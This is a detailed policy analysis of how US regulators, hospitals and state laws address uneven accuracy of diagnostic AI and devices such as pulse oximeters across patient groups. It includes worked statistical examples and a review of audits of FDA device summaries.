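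In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS agency that runs the certification programme, proposed dropping these requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, its reasons were that nobody had shown the requirements to be clinically useful and that they conflicted with White House policy on AI. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It is much milder than the draft overall, abolishing 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removed the AI disclosures, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*, and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of their tools.

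ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duty therefore still applies in early December 2026, with a few weeks left. A hospital that wants this information for its current tools should save a copy now.

ONC has a point about usefulness, since a page of 31 items inside a record system is easy to ignore and no good study shows that it changed a clinical decision. But the requirement had been running for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, which left little time to find out. The requirement also helped hospitals meet their Section 1557 duty, because the Office for Civil Rights suggests asking vendors about inputs as a way to do so. Removing it would leave hospitals with that duty but without the rule that made vendors answer.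 The office also considers what information a provider had received from the developer, so a hospital that knows less may have to do less. Hospitals would then have to get the information through their contracts. A large hospital system can refuse to buy without subgroup results, but a rural clinic usually accepts the standard terms.

### State laws

States have passed many laws on AI in health care, most of them about disclosure and human oversight. Very few address accuracy across patient groups.

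| State law | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Providers must tell patients when generative AI wrote a clinical message, unless a licensed professional reviewed it |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Insurers' AI for approving care must not discriminate, and a licensed professional must make any denial on medical grounds |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review its output and tell patients about it |
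| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Providers must disclose AI used in care; nobody may deploy AI intending to discriminate unlawfully |

The second Texas law adds that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, which brings it close to the new federal position. Colorado's 2024 law instead required reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful unequal effects. It exempted many FDA-authorised products, as well as recommendations that a clinician has to act on, so it would not have covered much diagnostic AI. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 so they could rewrite it, and the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to what applies in Colorado. In December 2025 President Trump singled out the Colorado law in an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though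 a court might strike one down.

Older civil rights laws may matter more than any of these. California bars discrimination in programmes that receive state money, and its regulations extend the ban to discriminatory effects. Individuals there can sue for a court order to stop the discrimination, whereas federal law largely no longer lets them sue over discriminatory effects.

### Software that the FDA does not review

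The FDA's subgroup recommendations all apply to marketing submissions. Software outside the device definition needs no submission, so its maker never has to show a regulator which patients were in the data. Congress created the exclusion for software that advises clinicians, and the FDA decides in practice how far it extends. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent changes in this area as somewhat deregulatory.

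Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. In the January 2026 version, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program that suggests a single likely diagnosis from the notes and laboratory results in a patient's record has a better chance of avoiding review than it had a year earlier. The FDA still considers software a device if it is for emergencies that leave no time to check its reasoning.

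The justification for the exclusion is that a clinician can review the basis for each recommendation and reject a bad one. A clinician can catch a mistake this way if it is visible in one patient's record, but cannot detect an error rate. Suppose a program misses lupus in 40% of the Black women who have it and 20% of the white women. A family doctor might see one or two new cases of lupus in several years, and each missed diagnosis would look like an ordinary difficult case. Only someone counting across hundreds of patients could see the pattern, and the FDA, which would otherwise have asked for that count, does not review excluded software. The FDA has advised makers of exempt software to describe their data and any groups in which the software is untested, so that clinicians can judge for themselves, but nobody checks whether makers follow this advice.

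The FDA's wellness policy leaves a separate gap, because the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. In January 2026 it clarified that these can include wearables that use light to estimate blood pressure, oxygen or glucose without piercing the skin, provided the maker does not claim to diagnose or manage a disease. Pulse oximeters use the same kind of measurement, which is less accurate on darker skin. A hospital oximeter must go through the FDA, which can ask how it performs across skin tones, but a wristband that shows a similar number may not have to. If the owner takes the readings to a doctor who relies on them, the wristband may count as a decision support tool under Section 1557, and the doctor would then be the first person with a legal duty to ask about skin colour.

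### Reporting checklists and accreditation

A hospital can check a vendor's evidence against the standards researchers use to report diagnostic studies. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends an older checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its 40 items include new ones on how the researchers assembled the data, how they tested the AI, and algorithmic bias. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items and covers models that estimate the probability of a condition or a future event. It calls for researchers to report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and to describe known health inequalities in the area and anything they did about fairness.

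Both are voluntary, although medical journals often ask authors to complete such a checklist. They govern only what a paper reports, so a study can comply fully with 15 patients from one group, or with no subgroup analysis, as long as the paper reports this. This disclosure still helps a buyer tell a tool that nobody tested in older women from one that was tested in them and passed.

The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits most American hospitals, and its approval can replace a government inspection when a hospital joins Medicare. In September 2025, the commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring, and the assessment of risk and bias. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask whether a vendor tested its tool on people like their own patients,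 and should keep checking the tool after they install it. Hospitals cannot lose accreditation for ignoring the guidance, though it could become a requirement. The American Medical Informatics Association's newsletter, *Washington Download* (2025), reports that the association cited the coalition's guide when it asked the FDA for continuous monitoring across diverse populations.

### Testing a purchased tool on the hospital's own patients

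Vendors' accuracy figures do not always hold in a new hospital. The best-known case is a sepsis alert sold by Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and reported in 2021 that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of stays. Those figures cover all patients together and do not show whether accuracy differed between groups. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals responding to a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias.

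A hospital that buys software to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina might screen 6,000 people a year, 600 of whom have the disease. It would first compare the patients, cameras and cut-off score in the vendor's study with its own. Then it would run the software silently while staff worked as usual, so the results affected nobody's care.

As with monitoring after sale, the difficult part is finding the cases the software misses, so eye specialists have to check some of the cleared patients as well as the flagged ones. Suppose the software flags 1,158 people, of whom 510 have the disease, and clears the other 4,842. If specialists checked a random one in five of the cleared patients, they would review 968 photographs and find about 18 missed cases. Multiplying by five gives an estimated 90 missed cases in all, and so a sensitivity of 510 out of 600, or 85%.

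Checking one in five cleared patients is not enough for a small group. Suppose 720 of the patients need an interpreter, 72 of them have the disease, and the software catches 54 and misses 18. A one-in-five sample would find only three or four of the missed cases, and finding one more or one fewer would shift the estimated sensitivity by about five points. The hospital should check every cleared patient in this group, which means 588 photographs instead of about 118. In total, the specialists would examine roughly 2,600 photographs, which would take 130 hours at three minutes each. After a year, the hospital would estimate a sensitivity of 75% for patients who need interpreters, with a 95% interval from 64% to 84%, against about 86% for everyone else. That difference would be good reason to suspect a gap, but not quite enough to prove one.

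The next step is to find out why. If the photographs are blurred because staff could not explain to patients where to look, the remedy is an interpreter at the camera, which costs less than a new algorithm and raises none of the legal questions about treating groups differently. If the images are fine, the hospital can take the figures to the vendor, have a specialist read every photograph the software clears until the problem is solved, or stop using the product. It can change the cut-off only if the software allows it, and the Office for Civil Rights considers, among other things, whether a tool has been customised. The hospital has to repeat some of this work whenever the vendor updates the model.

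In the same proportions, a clinic that screens 300 people with diabetes a year would see 36 who need an interpreter, about four of whom have the disease. If the software missed half of all cases in this group, it would still catch at least three of the four nearly a third of the time, giving the clinic no reason to suspect a problem. The clinic would need 20 years to collect the 72 cases that the hospital saw in one. It may also have no eye specialist, which is probably why it bought the software.

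The clinic can ask the vendor for results from similar patients, pool its results with other clinics that use the same product, or rely on a nearby hospital's test if the two sites have similar patients and cameras. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that lets imaging practices compare how their AI tools perform, and a shared registry suits small providers better than separate audits. Hospital and doctors' organisations had a similar difficulty in mind when they told the FDA in 2026 that makers should be accountable for generative AI, since only the maker sees results from every site. For now, the clinic has a lighter legal duty because it is small, so its patients have less protection.

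## What regulators can do about a missing or poor subgroup result

A small clinic can rarely find out for itself that a tool fails one group of patients, so those patients depend on the regulator. The developer may never have tested the tool on that group, or may have tested it and found that it did worse. Most of the FDA's powers depend on evidence of risk, and a developer that never ran the test does not have that evidence. The table lists the FDA's powers in the order it could use them.

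| Power | If nobody measured the group | If the tool did worse in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Request for more data | Available if the FDA needs the answer to reach a decision | Available, to find the cause or test a fix |
| Refusal | Hard to justify when overall results are good | Justified if the tool is unsafe for the group |
| Narrower intended use | Limits the label to groups the maker studied | Leaves the badly served group off the label |
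| Warning in the label | States that data are lacking | States the gap |
| Special controls | Make every later maker test the group | Can also set a minimum accuracy |
| Conditions of premarket approval | Can require a study after sale | Can require a study and regular reports |
| Ordered postmarket study | Needs a risk of serious harm | Same test, easier to meet |
| Adverse event reports | Rarely reveal the problem | Record single injuries, seldom a pattern |
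| Recall | Almost no grounds | Available if the gap endangers health |

### Decisions before sale

The FDA has the most influence before a device goes on sale, because the maker needs its permission. A reviewer who notices a missing group can put the application on hold and ask for data, and the maker of a 510(k) device then has 180 days to answer. But by law the FDA may ask only for the least burdensome information it needs to decide whether the device is equivalent to its predicate. If nobody tested the predicate on dark skin either, the reviewer has weak grounds for insisting on that data. A poor result gives the reviewer stronger grounds, although it is hard to show that a device is worse than its predicate in a group where the predicate's accuracy is unknown.

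If the data do not show equivalence, the FDA must refuse clearance. The maker can then resubmit with better data or file a De Novo request. The FDA does not publish these refusals, so nobody outside the agency knows how often a subgroup result has caused one.

The FDA can use a narrower label and a warning, as DermaSensor shows. This handheld device shines light on a suspicious mole and advises a family doctor to "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The agency granted the device's De Novo request in January 2024. According to the decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, the device detected 42 of 48 melanomas and severely abnormal moles in the main study, but only five of seven in patients under 40. The label covers patients aged 40 and above. Whatever the reason for that limit, it excluded the seven younger cases from the result for the intended use population,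 which raised sensitivity from 88% to 90%.

The device's label still covered patients with darker skin. The study had only 12 melanomas from patients in the three darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight. The device detected ten of them and family doctors working without it detected eight, which the FDA took to suggest a margin of safety. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity runs from 55% to 95%. In a separate study, doctors decided about each lesion before and after seeing the device's result. For skin type IV, the share of melanoma assessments that ended in a referral fell from 73% to 58% after they saw the result. These percentages come from two melanomas, so they only justify collecting more cases.

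The label warns that there are fewer data on melanoma in these patients and tells doctors to base referral mainly on their own clinical concern. That instruction makes it more useful than most warnings. The label also rules out the palms, the soles and the skin under the nails, which are common sites for melanoma in people with dark skin, so a seemingly neutral limit on body site excludes a larger share of their cancers. The FDA also required the maker to carry out further validation in patients after sale, The Hospitalist reported.

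### Special controls that require subgroup results

The FDA has also written subgroup testing into some special controls, which are binding. One set came from *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock*, the FDA's decision on a sock that measures a baby's pulse and blood oxygen at home. The first control in the set requires "Evaluation of the effect of confounding variables, like skin pigmentation, on performance".

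The rule does not specify how many people with dark skin a maker must test or how well the device must perform on them. Owlet tested accuracy at low oxygen levels on 18 healthy adults, since it would be unethical to lower a baby's oxygen deliberately. It also checked signal quality in 70 children whose skin covered the full Fitzpatrick range, and found that it did not deteriorate with skin tone. Good signal quality is encouraging but doesn't establish that readings are accurate, and the public summary reports no accuracy figures by skin tone.

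The most detailed example is 21 CFR 878.1820, which covers software that helps skin cancer specialists judge a suspicious lesion. The FDA created it in a Federal Register order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), which took effect on 24 April 2026. Makers must test the software on a representative range of ages, body sites and skin types, and their "analysis of standalone performance must include subgroup analysis by relevant risk factors". The label must give results for all clinically relevant subgroups and describe the patients in the training data. It must also identify "subpopulations for which the device may not perform as expected" and those for which it has not been validated. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices would only recommend these measures.

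The regulation also requires the software to detect at least 90% of lesions with high metastatic potential, meaning cancers likely to spread, unless the maker gives a clinical reason for accepting less. This minimum applies to patients as a whole. Suppose a test set contains 190 melanomas in light skin and ten in dark skin, and the software detects 175 of the first group and six of the second. It meets the minimum, with 90.5% overall, but misses four of the ten melanomas in dark skin. The maker would have to print the six out of ten in the label, and a reviewer would see it, but the regulation does not automatically fail the device for it.

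The FDA imposed these controls in exchange for an easier route to market. Its order moved two older kinds of device from Class III to Class II, so new ones need a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. When an advisory panel considered the change in July 2022, most members thought there was too little information to write adequate special controls, and several opposed the change. The FDA replied that the devices only assist a trained specialist who has already found the lesion suspicious, and that it had enough evidence from one device's approval file, published research and its own databases of reported problems. It adopted much of what the panel asked for on subgroups, including testing across skin types. The trade seems reasonable for patients with dark skin, because the old route required annual reports and inspections before approval but didn't require every maker to name the groups it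 had not tested.

### What the law requires after sale

Unlike a premarket approval, a 510(k) clearance generally does not require the maker to study the device after sale, because the FDA has only found that the device matched its predicate on the evidence submitted and has not licensed the maker on continuing terms. The FDA also does not generally check the maker's quality system when it reviews a 510(k). That system must handle complaints, correct faults and manage risk, but a maker can do all of this without measuring accuracy in a particular group. Unless special controls require that measurement, the FDA has to issue a separate order to require it.

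The FDA can separately order a study of a Class II or III device under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The study can normally last up to three years. A cancer tool that often missed tumours in one group could meet that test. The case would be harder to make for an untested group, because the FDA would have to argue from how serious a failure would be before anyone had seen one.

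The skin cancer regulation avoids the difficulty by requiring makers to collect data after sale unless the FDA decides that the evidence from before sale is enough. The agency gives patient groups with few cases as one reason for the requirement. According to the Federal Register, the FDA generally expects a study plan within 30 days of clearance and aims to agree it within 90. The first patient should enrol within six months of that agreement, half within two years and all within three. A group missing from the original study could therefore wait more than three years for a result while doctors use the tool on its members. Still, a slow timetable that the FDA can enforce is better than having no timetable, which is the usual position.

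The FDA invited comments until 1 December 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. In a law firm's commentary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, Yoo and Bailey thought the agency might one day require monitoring plans in submissions. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team led by MIT researchers has proposed trials after clearance, with at least 2,000 patients at several centres and subgroup analyses planned in advance. Trials of that size would still include only a few cases from each small group.

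Every maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In ordinary use, DermaSensor's false negatives would count as adverse events. But a missed cancer is recorded only if somebody later finds it, remembers that a device had cleared the patient, suspects the device and files a report. Doctors' offices, unlike hospitals, do not have to report serious injuries, and DermaSensor is meant for family doctors.

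Even good reporting would hardly reveal a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a tool is used on 10,000 patients who have a disease, 500 of them from a minority. It misses 10% of cases in the majority (950 people) and 20% in the minority (100 people). If one miss in 50 is reported, the FDA receives 19 reports about the majority and two about the minority, compared with the one it would expect if accuracy were equal. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the FDA would not know how many minority patients the tool had been used on.

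A recall is the last resort. The FDA usually asks the firm to act voluntarily, and can order a recall only when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. A software update that fixes a dangerous gap can count as a recall, which gives a firm some reason to describe the fix as a routine improvement. The FDA could almost never order a recall of a tool with no subgroup data, because it would have no finding to act on.

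Under Article 56 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, a notified body may restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients when it issues a certificate, or require the manufacturer to carry out specific follow-up studies.

### Pulse oximeters

The best precedent for a known accuracy gap is the pulse oximeter, which long predates medical AI. It estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light passes through a finger. Melanin also absorbs light, and the calculation does not always allow for it correctly. The reading can therefore be too high in a patient with dark skin, and staff may withhold oxygen or other treatment.

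In 2005, Philip Bickler and colleagues published laboratory evidence that pulse oximeters are less accurate on dark skin when oxygen levels are low. The problem became a public issue in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at almost the same time. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, the blood test showed a level below 88% in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from white patients. The study was possible because intensive care units routinely take the blood test that serves as the reference standard, and their records include race. Few diagnostic AI tools are used in settings that routinely collect both a reference standard result and the patient's race.

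The usual accuracy measure for oximeters can hide large errors in a small subgroup. It squares each difference between the oximeter and the blood test, averages the squares over everyone in the study and takes the square root. Owlet's limit for this figure was 3 percentage points. Suppose a maker tests 15 people, and the device is wrong by 2 points in 13 with light skin and by 5 points in two with dark skin. The result is √((13 × 4 + 2 × 25) / 15), or 2.6, so the device passes. With a 5-point error, a true level of 87% can read as 92%.

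The FDA has responded thoroughly but slowly to differences in pulse oximeter accuracy between patients with dark and light skin. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the agency issued a safety warning in 2021, funded two hospital studies and held an expert meeting in 2022, published a discussion paper in 2023, and held a second meeting in February 2024. The 2022 panel concluded that the difference in accuracy put patients with dark skin at greater risk, and said poor circulation might explain some of the difference.

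In its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, issued on 7 January 2025, the FDA asks makers of new and existing oximeters to test whether their devices work comparably across skin tones. According to KTVZ, the studies should include at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each skin tone group. That is about 38 people with dark skin. Under the 2013 guidance, which remains in place until the FDA finishes the new one, a study can include as few as two.

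The draft also relies on rewards. A maker with good results could print on the package that its oximeter performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would list such products on its website so that hospitals could choose them. The FDA expects some oximeters now on sale to pass unchanged and intends to review their label updates within 30 days. But the draft would not require makers to run the test on oximeters already on sale, and it does not cover oximeters sold only for wellness or sport. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reported that commenters wanted the FDA to explain the larger sample and to align the guidance with an international standard then in preparation.

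Taylor reported that in October 2026 the final version was only on the FDA's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year. Nearly six years after the Michigan study, the FDA had still not changed its formal recommendations, despite a known physical cause, a cheap reference test and two expert panels. It is unlikely to act faster on an unexplained gap in an AI tool's performance.

Some of the pressure has come from lawsuits. In November 2023 Roots Community Health Center, which runs clinics in Oakland, sued several makers and sellers of oximeters in a California state court, seeking to stop sales in the state without a warning about darker skin. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it had held that a 510(k) clearance generally does not block such claims,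 because the FDA has only found the device equivalent to another. The makers that face the lightest review before sale, including most makers of diagnostic AI, are therefore the most exposed to state lawsuits. Special controls can limit that exposure, because a specific federal requirement can override a conflicting state one.

### Choosing between the remedies

Suppose 900 patients in a larger group and 100 in a smaller one have a disease each year, and doctors without the tool detect 70% of cases in both groups. The tool raises this to 90% in the larger group. In the smaller group it might detect 60%, which is worse than the doctors, or 75%, which is better. The table shows detected cases but not false alarms.

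| Decision | Cases found if the tool detects 60% in the smaller group | Cases found if it detects 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the tool | 700 | 700 |
| Allow it for the larger group only | 880 | 880 |
| Allow it for everyone | 870 | 885 |

The FDA can tell whether restricting a device would protect a smaller patient group or deprive it of a useful tool only if the maker has measured the device's performance in that group. If the maker hasn't, requiring a study with a deadline addresses the problem directly, and the skin cancer regulation is the closest model for such a requirement. Until the study's results are in, the other remedies are guesses.

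Refusal does badly on this count because it denies the tool to the 900 people the tool would serve well, a form of levelling down. Its defenders can answer that the table covers only one year. A maker has little reason to pay for a study of 100 patients once its tool is on sale, but a strong reason while it is waiting for permission. Suppose the maker returns a year after refusal with a tool that detects 90% in both groups. Compared with selling to the larger group only, the delay would miss 180 cases in the first year and then detect 20 more each year, so it would take nine years to make up the loss. That assumes the maker comes back, and that it would never have fixed the tool otherwise. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse-served group would not accept a straight count of cases, but would still need some reason to think that refusal gets those patients a better tool. Refusal is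 easier to defend when the tool harms the smaller group and nobody can keep it away from them, as with software that automatically reads every scan in a hospital.

Restriction gives the best total in the first column if clinics follow it. US doctors may lawfully use an authorised device outside its label. Software can block use when someone enters an age under 40, but it often has no information about skin tone or first language. Restriction also leaves the excluded patients without the device, and the maker can sell to nine-tenths of the market with no obligation to extend the device to the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept restriction only alongside an urgent effort to collect the missing data, but the FDA cannot require that effort through its usual 510(k) clearance.

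A warning keeps the tool available to everyone and leaves the decision to a doctor who can see the patient. In the first column, the total would be 880, the same as under restriction, if every doctor ignored the tool for the smaller group, and 875 if half of them did. The warning's value therefore depends on how many doctors read it and know what to do instead. A device is legally misbranded if required information is not prominent enough for an ordinary person to be likely to read and understand it. But a radiologist usually sees an AI result on a screen, and somebody else in the hospital may have read the label a year earlier, so a warning would work better next to the result. In the second column, a vague warning does harm by steering doctors away from a tool that would have helped.

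Group-specific thresholds could reduce the gap directly. A lower threshold for the smaller group would find more of its cases but also raise more false alarms, and nobody else would lose accuracy. The maker needs enough cases to set the threshold, though. If it chose one that caught 11 of 12 melanomas in dark skin, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 65% to 99%. Changing a threshold after clearance would also probably require a new 510(k), unless the FDA had already cleared a plan for the change. Hospitals also now face more legal risk if they use a threshold that depends on race.

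Oximeters may be able to avoid that last objection. In its draft, the FDA asks makers to describe any method their device uses to correct for melanin in the skin. A device that measures pigment can adjust its reading for how much light each patient's skin absorbs, without using data on race.

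## What the public record shows about subgroup reporting

A regulator can correct a performance gap between patient groups only after someone has measured it. People outside the FDA cannot see what makers submit to the agency, so several research teams have reviewed the public summaries of authorised AI devices, and they found that most do not include results for separate groups. The published percentages range from 28.7% of studies with data on sex to 91.3% of devices with no assessment of bias, and they are hard to reconcile because the teams counted different things and used different totals.

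### Counting the US summaries

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The summaries of 505 devices reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that there had been none, and 180 did not include this information. Information by sex was available for 145 (28.7%) of the 505 studies, and information by age for 117 (23.2%).

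Those figures fall to 16% and 13% when all 903 devices are counted. Dividing by 903 makes the record look worse than it is, because some of the devices only sort a radiologist's worklist or link related scans and have no diagnostic accuracy to report. The record looks better with 505 as the total because that leaves out every device whose maker did no clinical study. Only 183 of the 505 summaries gave a sensitivity for patients as a whole, and a summary without that figure is unlikely to have one for women.

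Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 691 devices authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. They found results reported separately by sex, age, race or another trait, which they called a bias assessment, for 60 devices, leaving 91.3% of the 691 without one. Sex was the most common trait (49 devices), followed by age (37) and race or ethnicity (17). One device had results by skin tone. They also reported that 95.5% of summaries lacked demographic information, a figure that concerns who took part in the study, not how the tool performed.

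*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Their public summaries gave patients' sex for 73 devices (43.5%) and race or ethnicity for 26 (15.5%). These figures only cover descriptions of the patients, and a maker can report that 52% of its patients were women without giving any accuracy figure for women.

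The 28.7% reported by Windecker and colleagues probably mixes accuracy results by sex with simple counts of men and women. They treat it as performance data in their conclusion, but in their results they call it "information on sex subgroups" and do not separate accuracy from patient numbers. Lin and colleagues found results by sex for 49 of 691 devices. If Windecker and colleagues had counted only such results, their total of 145 would have to include 96 of the roughly 212 devices added to the list since then, or 45%. Almost the same share of 2024 summaries mentioned patients' sex at all, so many of the 145 probably gave only the number of men and women.

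Reviews also seem to define "demographic data" differently. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023, in which 77.9% of summaries lacked demographic data. Lin and colleagues read nearly the same set and put the figure at 95.5%. They sorted all 31 of their devices with demographic data by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities, which suggests that they counted a summary only if it gave race or ethnicity. If so, the two reviews nearly agree on the share of summaries that gave race or ethnicity, which was 4.5% in Lin and colleagues' review and 3.6% in the other.

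The table puts the audits on the same footing, as shares of all the devices each one covered.

| Audit | Devices | Summaries describing the patients | Summaries giving results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, 1995 to July 2023 | 4.5%, apparently for race or ethnicity | 7% by sex, 5% by age, 2.5% by race or ethnicity |
| Review cited in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* | 692, 1995 to 2023 | 22% for any trait, 3.6% for race or ethnicity | Not given |
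| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 16% for sex, 13% for age | Probably included in the previous column |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, 2024 only | 43.5% for sex, 15.5% for race or ethnicity | Not counted |

Summaries have improved. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites a count by the news site STAT, which found that of 161 AI products the FDA authorised from 2012 to 2020, seven disclosed the racial make-up of their study populations and 13 the split between men and women. Lin and colleagues found results by group for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of those authorised since. All four audits in the table stop before the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, so they cannot show whether it affected reporting.

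In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 to a registered clinical trial. Nine of the 34 reported any subgroup analysis, most often by sex (five trials) or age (four). Three reported race or ethnicity and none reported language. Some trials, particularly in neurology, excluded people who did not speak English.

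Nine in 1,357, or 0.7%, is a poor estimate of how many makers have looked at subgroups, because makers test most diagnostic AI on stored scans or recordings, and such tests seldom appear in a trial registry. The team also found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so it would have missed any trial not mentioned there. The figure is better evidence of how rarely anyone follows new patients to see whether a tool works for all of them.

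### Journals, labels and other countries

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 peer-reviewed studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 (72%) gave the number of patients in groups defined by age, sex or race. Only 77 (14%) also gave the product's performance in those groups, and eight gave both for race or ethnicity.

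Walston and colleagues found no significant rise over time in the share of studies with subgroup results. They estimated that the odds of including such results rose by 4% a year, with a 95% interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. Over ten years, the odds could therefore have fallen by about a third or more than tripled. This finding is compatible with the improvement in FDA summaries and does not show that reporting in journals has not changed. Manufacturer-funded studies were no more or less likely to include subgroup results, though that comparison was also imprecise.

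They also worked out how much an average can hide. The lowest sensitivity a group could have is

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / the group's share of the patients with the disease

Studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and about 47% of the patients were women. At those rates, among 1,000 people with the disease, 470 would be women and the product would miss 160 people. If all 160 were women, its sensitivity for women would be 66%. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset, or 140 of the 1,000. All 140 could be among the 160 missed, which would make the sensitivity for Asian patients zero. These are the worst cases the published average permits, not expected results, but they show that readers can learn almost nothing from an 84% average about a group that small.

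Studies that report subgroup results are often too small to measure them precisely. For tuberculosis software with a sensitivity near 90%, Walston and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure sensitivity in each sex to within five percentage points. They estimated that 14 of 21 published datasets were probably too small to compare men and women, which is the easiest subgroup comparison to recruit for.

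*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved as medical software by the end of 2024. Japanese law requires these inserts, and the researchers regard them as the first place a clinician would look for information about a product. No insert gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, and 16 gave the number of cases without describing the patients.

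Three inserts did give results by make of scanner. Software for finding lung nodules, for example, had a sensitivity of 65% to 69% across four makes. Manufacturers can therefore split their results when they or the regulator think a difference matters. Some of the other tests had few cases to split, with 30 for one product and 36 for another.

European products are harder to audit. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, the EU's public database, EUDAMED, records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI, so it can't be used to compile a list like the FDA's. Smaller samples suggest a similar lack of detail. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products, and totals ranged from 6% to 61% of the available points. Only five products had documents that stated where the training data came from.

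### What silence proves

Defenders of the FDA's process can fairly object that all these audits count public documents rather than the tests performed. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, reported that the agency publishes "releasable information" about listed devices and omits most of what applicants submitted. A reviewer could ask for results by age and sex, find them satisfactory and clear the device without any of this being made public. Lui and Wang (2026) criticise the summaries in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, but accept that a missing subgroup result does not establish that reviewers ignored the question. Abulibdeh and colleagues say the same about missing publications.

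A research letter in JAMA on dementia devices supports the objection. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*, Krista Chen and colleagues searched FDA summaries and journals for information on 24 authorised AI devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, 20 of which measure the volume of brain structures. They found validation data (from testing the finished model) in the summaries for two devices and in journal articles for ten. The summaries gave the sex of the validation patients for one device, and articles gave it for seven. An audit of the summaries alone would therefore have missed most of the information that was already public.

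The same letter also shows the limits of the objection. Even with journal articles included, half of the 24 devices had no public information about their training or validation data, and 23 had gaps in reporting disease status, age, sex, race or ethnicity. The articles added almost nothing on race or ethnicity. The summaries reported it for the validation patients of one device, and the articles reported it for none.

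Other evidence suggests limits on what the confidential files could contain. Makers of 218 of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined stated that they had done no clinical performance study. Some may have tested the software on stored images without calling it a clinical study, but the rest had no clinical results to break down by subgroup. The FDA only recommends subgroup analysis for most devices, so some files may not include it. Lin and colleagues also checked each device's instructions for use, which might report subgroup results missing from the summary, and found nothing relevant to their analysis. Most likely, makers have tested subgroups more often than the summaries suggest, and nobody outside the agency can tell which makers have.

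It makes little difference to a clinician whether a maker never tested its device by subgroup or kept the results private. Suppose reviewers see a sensitivity of 88% in white patients and 76% in Black patients, and clear the device because doctors working alone find 70% of cases in both groups. That may well be the right decision. But a radiologist who knows about the gap can look harder at a Black patient's scan when the software finds nothing, and one who doesn't know will trust a negative result equally in both groups. If the results stay confidential, the review protects patients only by blocking devices that perform too poorly to clear.

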